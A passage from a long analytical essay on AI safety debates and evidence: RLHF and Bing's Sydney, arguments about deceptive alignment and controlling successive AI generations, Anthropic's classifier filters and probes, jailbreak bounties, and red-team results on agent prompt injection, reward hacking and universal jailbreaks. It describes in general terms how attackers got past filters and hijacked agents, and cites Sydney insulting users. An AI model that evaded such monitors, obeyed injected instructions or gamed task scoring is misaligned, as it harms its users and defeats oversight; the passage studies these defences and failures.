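None of this explains Sydney very well, because Sydney had insulted users who weren't trying to trick it. The optimists needed a separate explanation, and Gwern Branwen's theory that Microsoft had skipped RLHF gave them one. Branwen was not an optimist, though, and the evidence that Microsoft skipped RLHF remains mixed.

If the theory is right, Sydney doesn't count against RLHF and might even count in its favour. OpenAI's own version of GPT-4, released a few weeks later, started from a closely related model, was properly trained with RLHF, and behaved far better.

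Pope drew this kind of lesson in the comments on his centralisation essay. He said GPT-4 was aligned "because OpenAI trained it to be aligned", and wasn't merely too weak to misbehave or waiting for a better moment. He also found Bing's outbursts somewhat reassuring, because some pessimists feared that a capable model would hide its hostility until it was safe to act, and Sydney had hidden nothing. His critic in the thread answered that a model of that level couldn't have kept up such a deception even if it had tried. That reply is fair, and it makes Sydney's openness weak evidence about later models that might be able to deceive in this way.

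Forum users had been arguing about how much RLHF mattered in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. One view was that RLHF made little difference to what companies earned, because imitating good conversations worked nearly as well, but a commenter credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. Sydney then looked like a natural experiment. On Branwen's account, Microsoft had used the next best method and got a product that one participant called "economically unviable", while trolls from the website 4chan had done much less damage with ChatGPT. The same participant predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix Sydney.

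Others doubted that the experiment was so clean. Sydney repeated itself a great deal, but OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA didn't, even though they hadn't had RLHF either. So perhaps Microsoft had done even the simpler training badly. Bing also differed from ChatGPT in having web search.

Mikhail Parakhin's remark in March 2023 about "RLHFed models" fits the prediction that Microsoft would turn to RLHF. But Microsoft had capped the length of chats in the meantime, and outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from each change.

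The skipped-training defence blames the company instead of the technique, which is awkward because that company released a chatbot without the technique even though it had OpenAI as a partner. Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn the way a brain does, wrote that even if controlling AI had an easy technical solution, people might not use it. They might be competing with one another, trust a safeguard that doesn't work, or want to see what happens. He thought an AI takeover was likely even if the technical problem was easy.

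### Would the methods keep working?

Pope made his most testable claim in the centralisation essay: "Current trends show AIs become more controllable and more robust as they scale." As evidence, he listed OpenAI's text-davinci-001, 002 and 003, ChatGPT and GPT-4 in order, and said each was more robustly aligned than the one before. He saw no strong reason why the trend should suddenly reverse.

He gave no measurements for this. The list also doesn't separate two causes, because OpenAI was improving its training as well as its models. Text-davinci-002, for instance, had only supervised fine-tuning, while 003 had RLHF. Better training may well have made the later models safer while greater size did nothing or, as Evan Hubinger suspected, made it harder to keep them safe. Sydney, which ran on GPT-4 and appeared between the last two models on the list, breaks the pattern if it belongs there.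 Pope could leave it out because Microsoft had done the fine-tuning, so his trend depends on the skipped-training defence.

He expected the trend to continue, predicting in the comments that "RLHF will just work on even superhumanly capable models". His critic expected the trend to reverse as soon as an AI became capable of reversing it.

The disagreement is largely about whether training can produce an AI that only pretends to be good, as Alexander had feared. Pope argued that training favours short computations. A model has a limited number of layers, and a computation that uses all of them can fit in only one way, while a shorter one can sit in several places. More settings of the model's internal numbers therefore produce the shorter one. An AI that is pretending needs more steps than one that just gives the good answer, because on every question it has to work out what its trainers want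 to see and why it should go along with them.

Belrose and Pope added that if an AI were secretly planning to kill someone, training would tend to dismantle the machinery for the plot and reuse it to improve performance. Byrnes objected that a person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain erasing it. Belrose asked why anyone would expect the human reward system to erase such desires. Nobody in the exchange had measured how often real training produces hidden aims, so they could only argue about which account was more plausible.

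Marks accepted much of the optimists' case. He agreed that developers have advantages over parents and teachers, and that AIs would have little trouble imitating human moral judgements. He was "very optimistic" about language models not much smarter than the smartest humans. But human raters reward answers that look good to them, and a sufficiently clever model might learn to deceive the raters instead of doing good work. Training would start to reward deception only once a model could do it well, so the problem might appear suddenly after years of steady improvement.

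Belrose and Pope said that each generation of controllable AIs could help to control the next, smarter one, and that this could continue indefinitely. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, thought the argument worked if each generation was reliably aligned with the one before. He thought it did not obviously work if people merely had enough monitoring to get useful labour out of AIs they didn't trust, because those AIs might turn on them once the tasks became too hard to check. Marks agreed, and said this was probably his biggest disagreement with Belrose and Pope. Their 1% estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI seemed too low to him without a concrete plan for getting from one generation to the next.

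Byrnes doubted that the evidence would carry over at all. He argued that the essay relied on the properties of language models and would have to be thrown out if people built powerful AI in some very different way. He added that an AI that keeps learning while it works, as a person does, may no longer be the AI its developer tested. Belrose "flatly" denied that the case depended on language models, saying it required only that the developer could adjust the AI's internals directly, and could interrupt its reasoning or return it to an earlier state. To address continual learning, Belrose suggested that the developer could let the AI learn in various environments as part of the tests.

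Nate Soares of MIRI was less impressed by access to the internals. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, he called it a reason for hope, but he saw a huge gap between having a model's numbers and understanding what goes on inside it, and he thought researchers were closing that gap too slowly. Belrose's argument doesn't strictly need that understanding, since training changes a model whether or not anyone can interpret it. But without it, a developer has to judge the result of training by the model's behaviour, which is where Marks expected trouble.

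### What events could test

Some of the optimists' claims were predictions. Others concerned the meaning of words, and no event could refute them.

- Pope predicted that successive models would be more controllable and harder to push off course. Tests of old and new models can check this.
- He also predicted that simple methods such as RLHF would go on working on models of superhuman ability. Failures in weaker models would count against this, but successes there can't confirm it.
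- If Pope's description of ChatGPT holds for later systems, they won't seek out ways around their own rules during ordinary use. Agents are the hard test.
- Pope expected that an AI which knew it was vulnerable and wanted to avoid successful attacks would take steps to protect itself. This is a prediction, but a loose one, because he didn't say how well the steps would work.
- If the skipped-training defence is right, companies that carry out RLHF properly shouldn't produce another Sydney. This is testable as long as nobody declares the training improper merely because the chatbot misbehaved.
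- Belrose and Pope predicted that each generation of AIs could help control the next. Their 1% estimate for extinction is a forecast too, though a few quiet years would fit much higher estimates as well.
- That a jailbreak is itself a method of control is a claim about meaning. It would remain true if every model failed on the first attempt.
- That a failure counts as misuse when a person brings it about is also a matter of definition. How often models break rules with nobody steering them there is a question of fact.

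## How classifier safeguards made jailbreaks harder

In 2023 both sides argued mostly about training. Scott Alexander thought RLHF would always leave gaps, while Quintin Pope expected it to keep working as models grew. In January 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic's safeguards team, described a defence that added two language models to monitor conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, and didn't depend on training Claude itself any better. One checked what users typed and the other checked what Claude wrote, and either could block the exchange.

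Bing already had a filter in February 2023, but it deleted Sydney's list of destructive acts only after Kevin Roose had read it. Meta released a general-purpose filter called Llama Guard later that year. Anthropic designed its filters much more narrowly, to stop people from extracting knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and then paid outsiders to try to break them.

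The team cared mainly about universal jailbreaks, because someone without scientific training who wanted to make a weapon would need detailed answers to a long series of questions and couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones.

### From written rules to a filter

The process starts with a *constitution*, a plain-English list of what the filters should allow and what they should block. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The rules for chemical weapons forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, but permit high-school chemistry, the properties of household chemicals and lists of common medicines. The permitted list is meant to limit *over-refusal*, the blocking of harmless requests, because a filter trained only on forbidden chemistry may block all chemistry.

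The team then used a "helpful-only" version of Claude, which was not trained to refuse requests, to write training questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed any refusals. Software multiplied the examples by translating them, rephrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model generated new attacks. The team also mixed in ordinary questions collected from contractors so that the filters would train on plenty of harmless text. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the rules and repeat the process.

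The input filter scores a user's message before Claude answers it. The output filter has a harder job, because users see Claude's answer as it appears, and a check at the end would repeat Bing's mistake. So after every token, the output filter estimates the probability $p$ that the complete answer will be harmful. Once the system stops an answer it can't take that back, so the score that matters after token $t$ is the highest estimate so far:

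$$\text{score}_t = \max_{s \le t}\, p_s$$

If the score passes a set threshold, the filter stops the answer. Sharma and colleagues tested the filter on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. In 1.17% of them, it stopped the answer only after harmful information had appeared on the screen.

### The prototype

Anthropic tested a first version with a *bug bounty*, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, run through the company HackerOne. About 800 people applied. Anthropic invited 405, and 183 actively took part. They knew how the system was built and tried to get it to answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a report and paid $95,000 in total.

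Participants submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six. When the team required answers as detailed as an unrestricted model's, no report had more than five, and the most successful participant reached six across all their submissions. The often-quoted "over 3,000 hours" of effort is a cautious figure. The central estimate was 4,720 hours, though it relies partly on participants' self-reported working time.

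A programming error made one report look like a universal jailbreak at first. The filter had flagged the forbidden text, but the error let up to 128 more tokens through to the user afterwards.

The prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it far from usable. A filter that refuses so much will also block many attacks, so the result showed that a robust filter was possible, but not yet that a commercial product could use one.

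The grading was also imperfect. Nicholas Carlini had warned that nobody can write a formula to separate dangerous text from harmless text, and the bounty ran into this problem. The highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading scheme, earning points for long or vague answers that Sharma and colleagues considered much less useful than their scores implied. That error favoured the attackers, so the scores probably overstate the real leakage. But the bounty paid in full for answers with half the detail, so participants had little reason to look for anything stronger.

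Even partial answers might seem alarming, since six questions out of ten is a lot. The paper offers a simple model of why they may not be enough. Suppose that making a weapon takes 50 steps, all of which have to succeed. With a fully detailed answer a beginner completes a step 95% of the time, and with a half-detailed answer 50% of the time. Suppose also that he gets full answers to 60% of his questions and half-detailed ones to the rest, which is roughly the best participant's record. His chance at each step is then

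$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

Over 50 steps, an unrestricted model would give him about an 8% chance of success ($0.95^{50}$), and the filtered one about two in a million ($0.77^{50}$). The size of that drop depends heavily on assuming he gets only one try at each step. A real person who failed at a step would often notice and ask again. Sharma and colleagues call this probability model illustrative, and the exact numbers shouldn't carry much weight.

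### A cheaper version, and the February 2025 challenge

The team then built filters meant for practical use, which ran on a smaller model, had a much longer list of permitted content, and covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic reported that, in a test of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against Claude without the filters and 4.4% with them. The filters raised the share of refused conversations on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

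The refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals, too few to be statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues wrote that the increase was more noticeable among chemistry questions.

These results are easy to confuse with the earlier ones. People spent thousands of hours attacking a prototype that refused almost half of its traffic. A later system's drawbacks were modest, but the January paper had tested that system only with automated attacks, which can't adapt after failing as a person can.

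From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic put a filtered version of Claude online and invited anyone to jailbreak it. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Almost 14,000 people tried it. Anthropic's analysis concentrates on the 339 who passed at least the first level. They made more than 300,000 attempts over roughly 3,700 combined hours.

No one passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had found a universal jailbreak. It called a second method borderline, because the attacker had to supply parts of an answer himself and rework the method for some of the questions. The other two entrants got answers to every question, but neither used a single method that worked for all of them. Two days into the challenge, Anthropic had announced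 prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. It paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

Anthropic argued that the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told entrants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the answer in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, when normally it could have watched for suspicious accounts and fixed vulnerabilities. Both points are reasonable, but a real attacker can also take longer than a week and need not tell Anthropic about a successful attack.

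The challenge showed that people could beat the filters and roughly how much effort it took, which was far more than for the DAN prompts of 2022. As with DAN, only the first person to find a method has to do that work. Others can copy a published method until the developer blocks it, so the filters' protection depends heavily on how quickly the developer finds out.

### What Anthropic deployed

Anthropic put the filters into regular use in May 2025 with a new model, Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but could no longer rule that out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the filters at first covered only biological weapons, and that the company was considering whether to cover other weapons of mass destruction.

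Anthropic said openly that the new measures had a narrow aim. They were not meant to address jailbreaks that aren't universal, or harms outside this field, so only Claude's ordinary safety training applied to a request for an insulting poem. They also weren't meant to keep someone from learning a single commonly available fact, such as the formula for the nerve agent sarin, although Anthropic noted that they might do so incidentally.

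Several other measures backed up the filters. Slower, more accurate detectors checked conversations afterwards, a permanent bug bounty rewarded people who reported universal jailbreaks, and outside firms watched public forums and black markets for them. Anthropic planned to respond to new jailbreaks within days or weeks by having a language model write many variations on them and retraining the filters on those. Anthropic said bounty hunters and other testers had already found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and that it had remedies for them.

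Training a filter on variations of an attack is the kind of patching Gwern Branwen mocked when he compared AI developers to C programmers. It works better than patching one prompt at a time because the filter also blocks similar attacks. But Anthropic's research found that it gave less protection against different kinds of attacks, and Branwen would expect the next attack to be one of those.

### The successor: Constitutional Classifiers++

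In January 2026 Anthropic described a new design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The team first attacked the older pair of filters again and found a weakness. The output filter checked answers without the user's question, so it could miss answers that looked harmless on their own but were harmful in light of that question.

The attacks made the model's answers less accurate. On a set of graduate-level science questions, two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. A beginner would get many wrong answers without knowing which ones were wrong. But one attack lowered the score much less than the other, which suggests that a patient attacker could find one that lowers it even less.

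The remedy was an *exchange classifier*, a single filter that scores Claude's answer together with the user's message. To compare designs, the team counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model. Testers found about half as many per attempt against the exchange classifier as against the older pair of filters. But the exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run, because it used a larger model to process the answers.

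Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation needed by splitting the work into two stages. A small filter checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger filter. The small filter can be oversensitive because a false alarm only triggers a second check, which the user never notices. In the version that used two ordinary filters, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage.

The last change replaced the lightweight filter with a *linear probe*, which needs even less computation. While a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations* at each layer, and normally discards them. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and treats the sum as a score for harmfulness. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little work. For Gemma 3 27B, a model from Google, the team calculated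 that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate filter needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

A probe is easily fooled by one odd token, so Cunningham and colleagues trained it on the average score over the last 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}\left(w \cdot a_{t-k} + b\right)$$

Here $a_t$ stands for the activations at token $t$, while $w$ and $b$ are the numbers that the probe learns. Another difficulty was that two conversations may open in the same innocent way and only one of them later turn to weapons. The training labels apply to whole conversations, so a probe trained in the usual way would learn to give the shared opening a 50% chance of being harmful. The team therefore weighted each position in proportion to $e^{\bar z_t}$. A position where the probe's score is −4 gets about 1/3,000 of the weight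 of one where it is +4. The probe incurs almost no penalty for treating the innocent opening as innocent, and a heavy one for raising a confident alarm in a conversation that stays harmless.

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red teaming, the probe did nearly as well as the large filter. The two made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either one alone. In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the large filter. The system judges those exchanges by a weighted sum of the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the filter.

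Cunningham and colleagues tested all four designs on human attackers and measured their refusals on live traffic:

| Design | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts by testers | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
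| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline figure, a 40-fold saving, compares the final system with the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four. Compared with the older pair, the saving is about 29-fold. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, so a company has little financial reason to leave the filter off.

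The evidence on robustness is more limited. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. If the system had been as weak as the older pair, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 such vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% or so chance of finding one or none. The same calculation can't distinguish the final system from the two-stage version that lacked a probe. The final system is probably more robust than the 2025 filters, but how much more is unknown.

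The bounty also didn't attract the strongest possible attackers. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without a probe, but according to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues mention no such success against the final system, although they also gave people far fewer attempts at it.

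### What a refusal rate of 0.05% means

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment, in which the system scored a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 without acting on the results. Out of every million exchanges, the probe would have passed about 55,000 to the larger filter, and the system would have refused 500. The increase of 0.38 percentage points that Anthropic measured in early 2025 would have meant 3,800 more refusals per million, and the prototype would have refused about 440,000.

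Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Most of that drop came before the new design, since the older pair of filters already had a rate of 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues measured it. Adding the probe raised the rate slightly, from 0.036% to 0.05%.

The 500 refusals include any that were correct. Nobody has published how often people ask Claude for help with weapons, but suppose that 20 exchanges in a million contain such a request and the filter catches all of them. The other 480 refusals, or 96%, would still be mistakes, because real attempts are so rare.

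Those mistakes also affect some users more than others. If 10,000 of the million exchanges concern biology or chemistry and all 500 refusals are among them, scientists and students in those subjects lose 5% of their exchanges, while everybody else loses none. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate filters did. To help professionals, Anthropic exempts organisations it has vetted from some of the filters, though this helps established laboratories more than it helps students.

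### Filters at OpenAI

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's 2025 safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 also worked in two stages. A fast filter checked whether a conversation was related to biology, and a second one that used more compute examined those that were. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for signs of a jailbreak.

The company later extended its protections to computer hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the model, released in March 2026, as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for "High" cyber capability, a level on OpenAI's own risk scale. OpenAI says these safeguards include a conversation monitor, action against particular accounts, and wider access for users it trusts. Requests about hacking are harder to filter than requests about biological weapons, because people who defend computer systems ask many of the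 same questions as people who attack them.

OpenAI also kept improving its models through training while filters were being added. It trained GPT-5 to give *safe completions*, answering as helpfully as it safely can instead of choosing between a full answer and a refusal. OpenAI reported that this improved safety compared with an earlier model, especially on questions with both good and bad uses.

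### A robust system around a weaker model

Sharma and colleagues tested how much of the improvement came from the filters and how much from safety training. Using a random tenth of the prompts from their first bounty, they measured the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that got a harmful answer, with different layers of protection switched on.

- With no safety training and no filters, about 16% of the prompts worked.
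- Safety training alone reduced that to about 14%.
- Adding the input filter brought it down to 2%.
- With both filters it was 0.5%.

The starting figure is low because many participants had changed the forbidden questions so much that even an unrestricted model revealed little. Safety training stopped only about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The 86% in the later test is consistent with the 14% here, because the later test included only attacks that worked on a model without safety training. Safety training stopped about one in seven of those.

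Safety training is still useful, because most people who want something dangerous from a chatbot ask for it directly, and training deals with those requests. The prompts in these tests came from people and programs that were trying to get around the training. Against them, Claude alone was not robust in early 2025, but the system that combined it with filters was fairly robust.

The numbers support Alexander's complaint about the model. Two years after ChatGPT, most determined attacks still got past RLHF and related training, even at a company that took jailbreaks very seriously. But he concluded that companies couldn't control what their chatbots did for strangers, and in a few fields Anthropic then became much better at controlling this without first fixing the model. The proof by Wolf and colleagues doesn't cover a model protected by classifiers.

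The filters don't count as a success for the optimists' forecast either, because that forecast was about the models and their training. Pope's rule of thumb that the last technique applied usually wins fits a filter, but he didn't predict that developers would add separate detectors.

The probe makes the distinction somewhat less clear because it uses the model's own activations. It therefore depends on access to the model's internals, which, as Pope pointed out, developers have and outsiders usually don't. But the probe only determines whether the user sees the model's output, and leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

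The system also stays robust only while the developer runs it. Someone who stole Claude's weights, the numbers that make up the model, could run it without the filters and would have only the safety training to get past. Anthropic introduced stricter security against such theft when it introduced the filters. When a developer publishes the weights, as Meta did with Llama, anyone can run the model without filters.

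These filters also would not have stopped Sydney, because its insults and declarations of love revealed no information about weapons. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers could write new rules to catch a model that misbehaves on its own, but all the tests they reported involved people trying to misuse a model.

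## What red-team tests found across models

Most of the evidence on Anthropic's filters came from Anthropic and compared one version of Claude's defences with another. Outside testers have run the same attacks on models from many companies, and their results are relevant to two of the disagreements from 2023. Quintin Pope expected models to become harder to push off course as they grew more capable, while FAR.AI thought resistance to attack might keep lagging behind capabilities. Gwern Branwen expected people to keep finding new jailbreaks for decades, while Scott Alexander thought finding them might soon be too hard for nearly everyone.

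### Gray Swan's competition on agents

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, held a public contest to break AI agents. These are language models that can use software tools, for example to send an email or make a payment. The resulting paper, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), describes 44 simulated jobs, each with rules for the agent to follow. One agent had access to medical records and was forbidden to show a patient anyone else's records. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make 22 models from eight companies break such rules, without knowing which model they were attacking.

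Attackers in the contest made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, roughly once in 29 tries. Every model failed repeatedly on every forbidden behaviour. That is a bad result, although the attackers had a month and could see immediately whether an attempt had succeeded, which a real criminal often couldn't.

Direct attacks, which the person chatting with the agent types in, succeeded in 5.7% of sessions. The rate was 27.1% for *indirect prompt injections*, in which somebody hides instructions in material that the agent reads while working for another person, such as a web page or an email. When the goal was a forbidden action, such as an unauthorised payment, the rates were 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones.

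Branwen had compared a retrieved web page to unsigned code from a stranger, and these figures support the comparison fairly well. But in an indirect injection, unlike a jailbreak, the user is the victim. The company can't respond by closing the account of whoever wrote the web page, as it can with a customer who keeps asking for nerve agents.

Gray Swan then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them on 19 models. With one attack per behaviour, the models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With ten attacks per behaviour, most models broke their rules on nearly all of them. A well-supplied attacker could get these results, but an average one would do much worse, because the attacks were hand-picked. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest, so nobody had designed the attacks for them.

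Attacks that beat the more robust models usually worked on the weaker ones too. The US standards agency NIST also saw this in data from a Gray Swan competition, and noted that attacks that beat weaker models did not usually work on more robust ones. An attacker who breaks the most robust model may therefore be able to break several others with very little extra work.

### Whether capability brings robustness

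The abstract of *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports only "limited correlation" between an agent's robustness and its size, capability or thinking time. The results don't refute Pope as clearly as that summary suggests.

The researchers measured capability by scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and compared these scores with how often attacks made for other models worked on each model. More capable models tended to be harder to break. The researchers call this correlation "non-negligible" but play it down with examples. The models o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed greatly in robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but it wasn't proportionally more resistant to attack.

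Two such pairs show that capability alone doesn't determine how robust a model is. The two could still be correlated, since a correlation can have many exceptions. With about twenty models from a handful of companies, it's also hard to separate the effect of capability from that of each company's effort. Claude models came out as the most robust, perhaps because Anthropic had worked harder on the problem.

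In that contest, giving models more time to reason before answering made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and barely changed o3-mini's robustness. Cisco later found a much bigger effect in a test of 15 closed models, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Attackers who kept going after a refusal succeeded 88% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, and turning on the model's reasoning mode cut that rate roughly in half.

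Cisco's ranking suggests that greater capability doesn't by itself make a model resist attacks. Sustained attacks succeeded least often, about 8% of the time, against Nova 2 Lite, one of Amazon's lighter models. Against Google's far more capable Gemini 3 Pro, the success rate rose from about 18% on single attempts to 73% under sustained attack. Nova's result may slightly overstate its safety, since a weak model can look safe because it can't write a useful harmful answer. Claude models let through only a few percent of single attempts and 11% to 16% of sustained ones. GPT-5.4 let through a similar share of single attempts but nearly 25% of sustained ones.

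Repetition matters so much that a rate for one attempt can be misleading. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

In November 2025, a Gray Swan test found that a single strong prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. The attempts were therefore not independent, and in some scenarios the injections evidently failed however often the attackers tried. Even so, attackers who made a hundred attempts were more likely than not to succeed against a model that did better than its rivals.

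Newer models have done better on tests of this kind. If the figures in The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) are right, 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, Opus 4.8 in 5.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. The Gray Swan set of 1,130 attacks behind these figures may not match the one from November, so comparing 2.0% with November's 33.6% isn't a reliable measure of progress. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were tested in the same comparison, though, and the gap between them supports Pope's expectation that successive models would improve.

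### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan opened the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests with reports on 78 model releases and 17 benchmarks. Models differed most on indirect prompt injection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that up to 15 attacks compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3%. The rate for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.7%, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg.

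These numbers are about hijacked agents. They don't mean that 2% of requests for a chemical weapon succeed against Gemini. For that, the tracker has separate tests, which give the chance that a single jailbreak attempt obtains the forbidden help:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

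The Gemini 4 line did best at ignoring hidden instructions, but one Gemini 4 model was about four times as likely as GPT-6.2 Astra to give help with chemical weapons on a single attempt. A model can easily be strong in one of these areas and weak in the other, probably because developers work on them separately. Even the lowest failure rates here aren't close to zero, and iAfrica reports that these safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

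A contest with human attackers gave a similar spread. Gray Swan reports that 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts from 16 to 27 November 2026 and succeeded in 2.8% of them. GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, at 0.3% per attempt, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL the easiest, at 11.4%. About three quarters of the entrants never succeeded. The overall rate in the 2025 contest was slightly higher, at 3.4%, but the tasks and models were different, so the two rates can't show a trend.

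The tracker also records *reward hacking*, in which an agent exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. No attacker is involved, so even strong defences against outsiders would not prevent it. iAfrica reports rates over 25 scenarios of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The tracker's independence is open to some question because Gray Swan does private testing for AI companies and developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Gray Swan (2026) said in its announcement that it pays for the public tests itself and keeps full editorial control. Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection, which at least suggests that the partnership didn't bias that result in Nvidia's favor.

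### Universal jailbreaks and expert time

We can't infer much from a 1% success rate per attempt about whether someone could get answers to a long series of questions. An attacker who wants that many answers would want a universal jailbreak, which works across questions. Professional testers at the UK AI Security Institute have looked for universal jailbreaks since the institute began testing in late 2023. In the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, they reported finding one in every system they had tested.

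According to Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities*, the time red-teamers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. AISI limited this finding to certain models and certain categories of request. Companies have put most of their effort into safeguards for a few fields, above all biological weapons, so an average over everything a chatbot refuses would show much less change.

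Several hours is still only one working day for one specialist. Anthropic's paid testers spent far longer on its newest filters without finding a universal jailbreak. The difference probably has a lot to do with skill and tools, since outside experts did beat a closely related version. The number of hours therefore means little without knowing who did the testing.

As of December 2025, AISI's testers had found a vulnerability in every system they tested, which fits Branwen's view, but finding one had started to take more expert time, which fits Alexander's. Nicholas Carlini, who feared that researchers would publish defences nobody could verify, helped carry out a 2025 study in which attackers who adapted to each published defence beat most of the ones they tried. This is more evidence for Branwen's view, although published defences differ from the layered systems that the largest companies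 run.

In July 2026, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker well known for jailbreaking new models soon after their release, made the far stronger claim that he had a method that works on all models. The claim is unverified. To confirm it, somebody else would have to run the method on many requests in each forbidden field, on each company's current model, and check that the answers were useful. A few striking answers wouldn't be enough, because getting one bad answer out of a chatbot has never been very difficult.

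If testers can break every system given enough time, it is more useful to measure how much effort a jailbreak takes than to ask whether one is possible. Safe makers have long sold safes by the number of minutes the door withstands a skilled burglar with good tools. A thirty-minute rating can be accurate even if a burglar with an hour could open the safe, but only if the testers are about as good as real burglars. Measurements of AI safeguards have trouble meeting that condition.

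### FAR.AI's leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), published by FAR.AI on 29 July 2026, ranks the flagship models of four companies and gives the cost of jailbreaking in dollars. The team collected 67 components of known jailbreaks, largely from public papers, code repositories and forums. A computer combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer put together 500 more by hand.

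The forbidden requests covered five fields, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, the team first tried every attack on eight requests per field and dropped it if it got answers to fewer than four. The team then tried the remaining attacks on 24 other requests, and those that got answers to at least half went on to the full set. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it got answers to at least 75% of the requests in one field.

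| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
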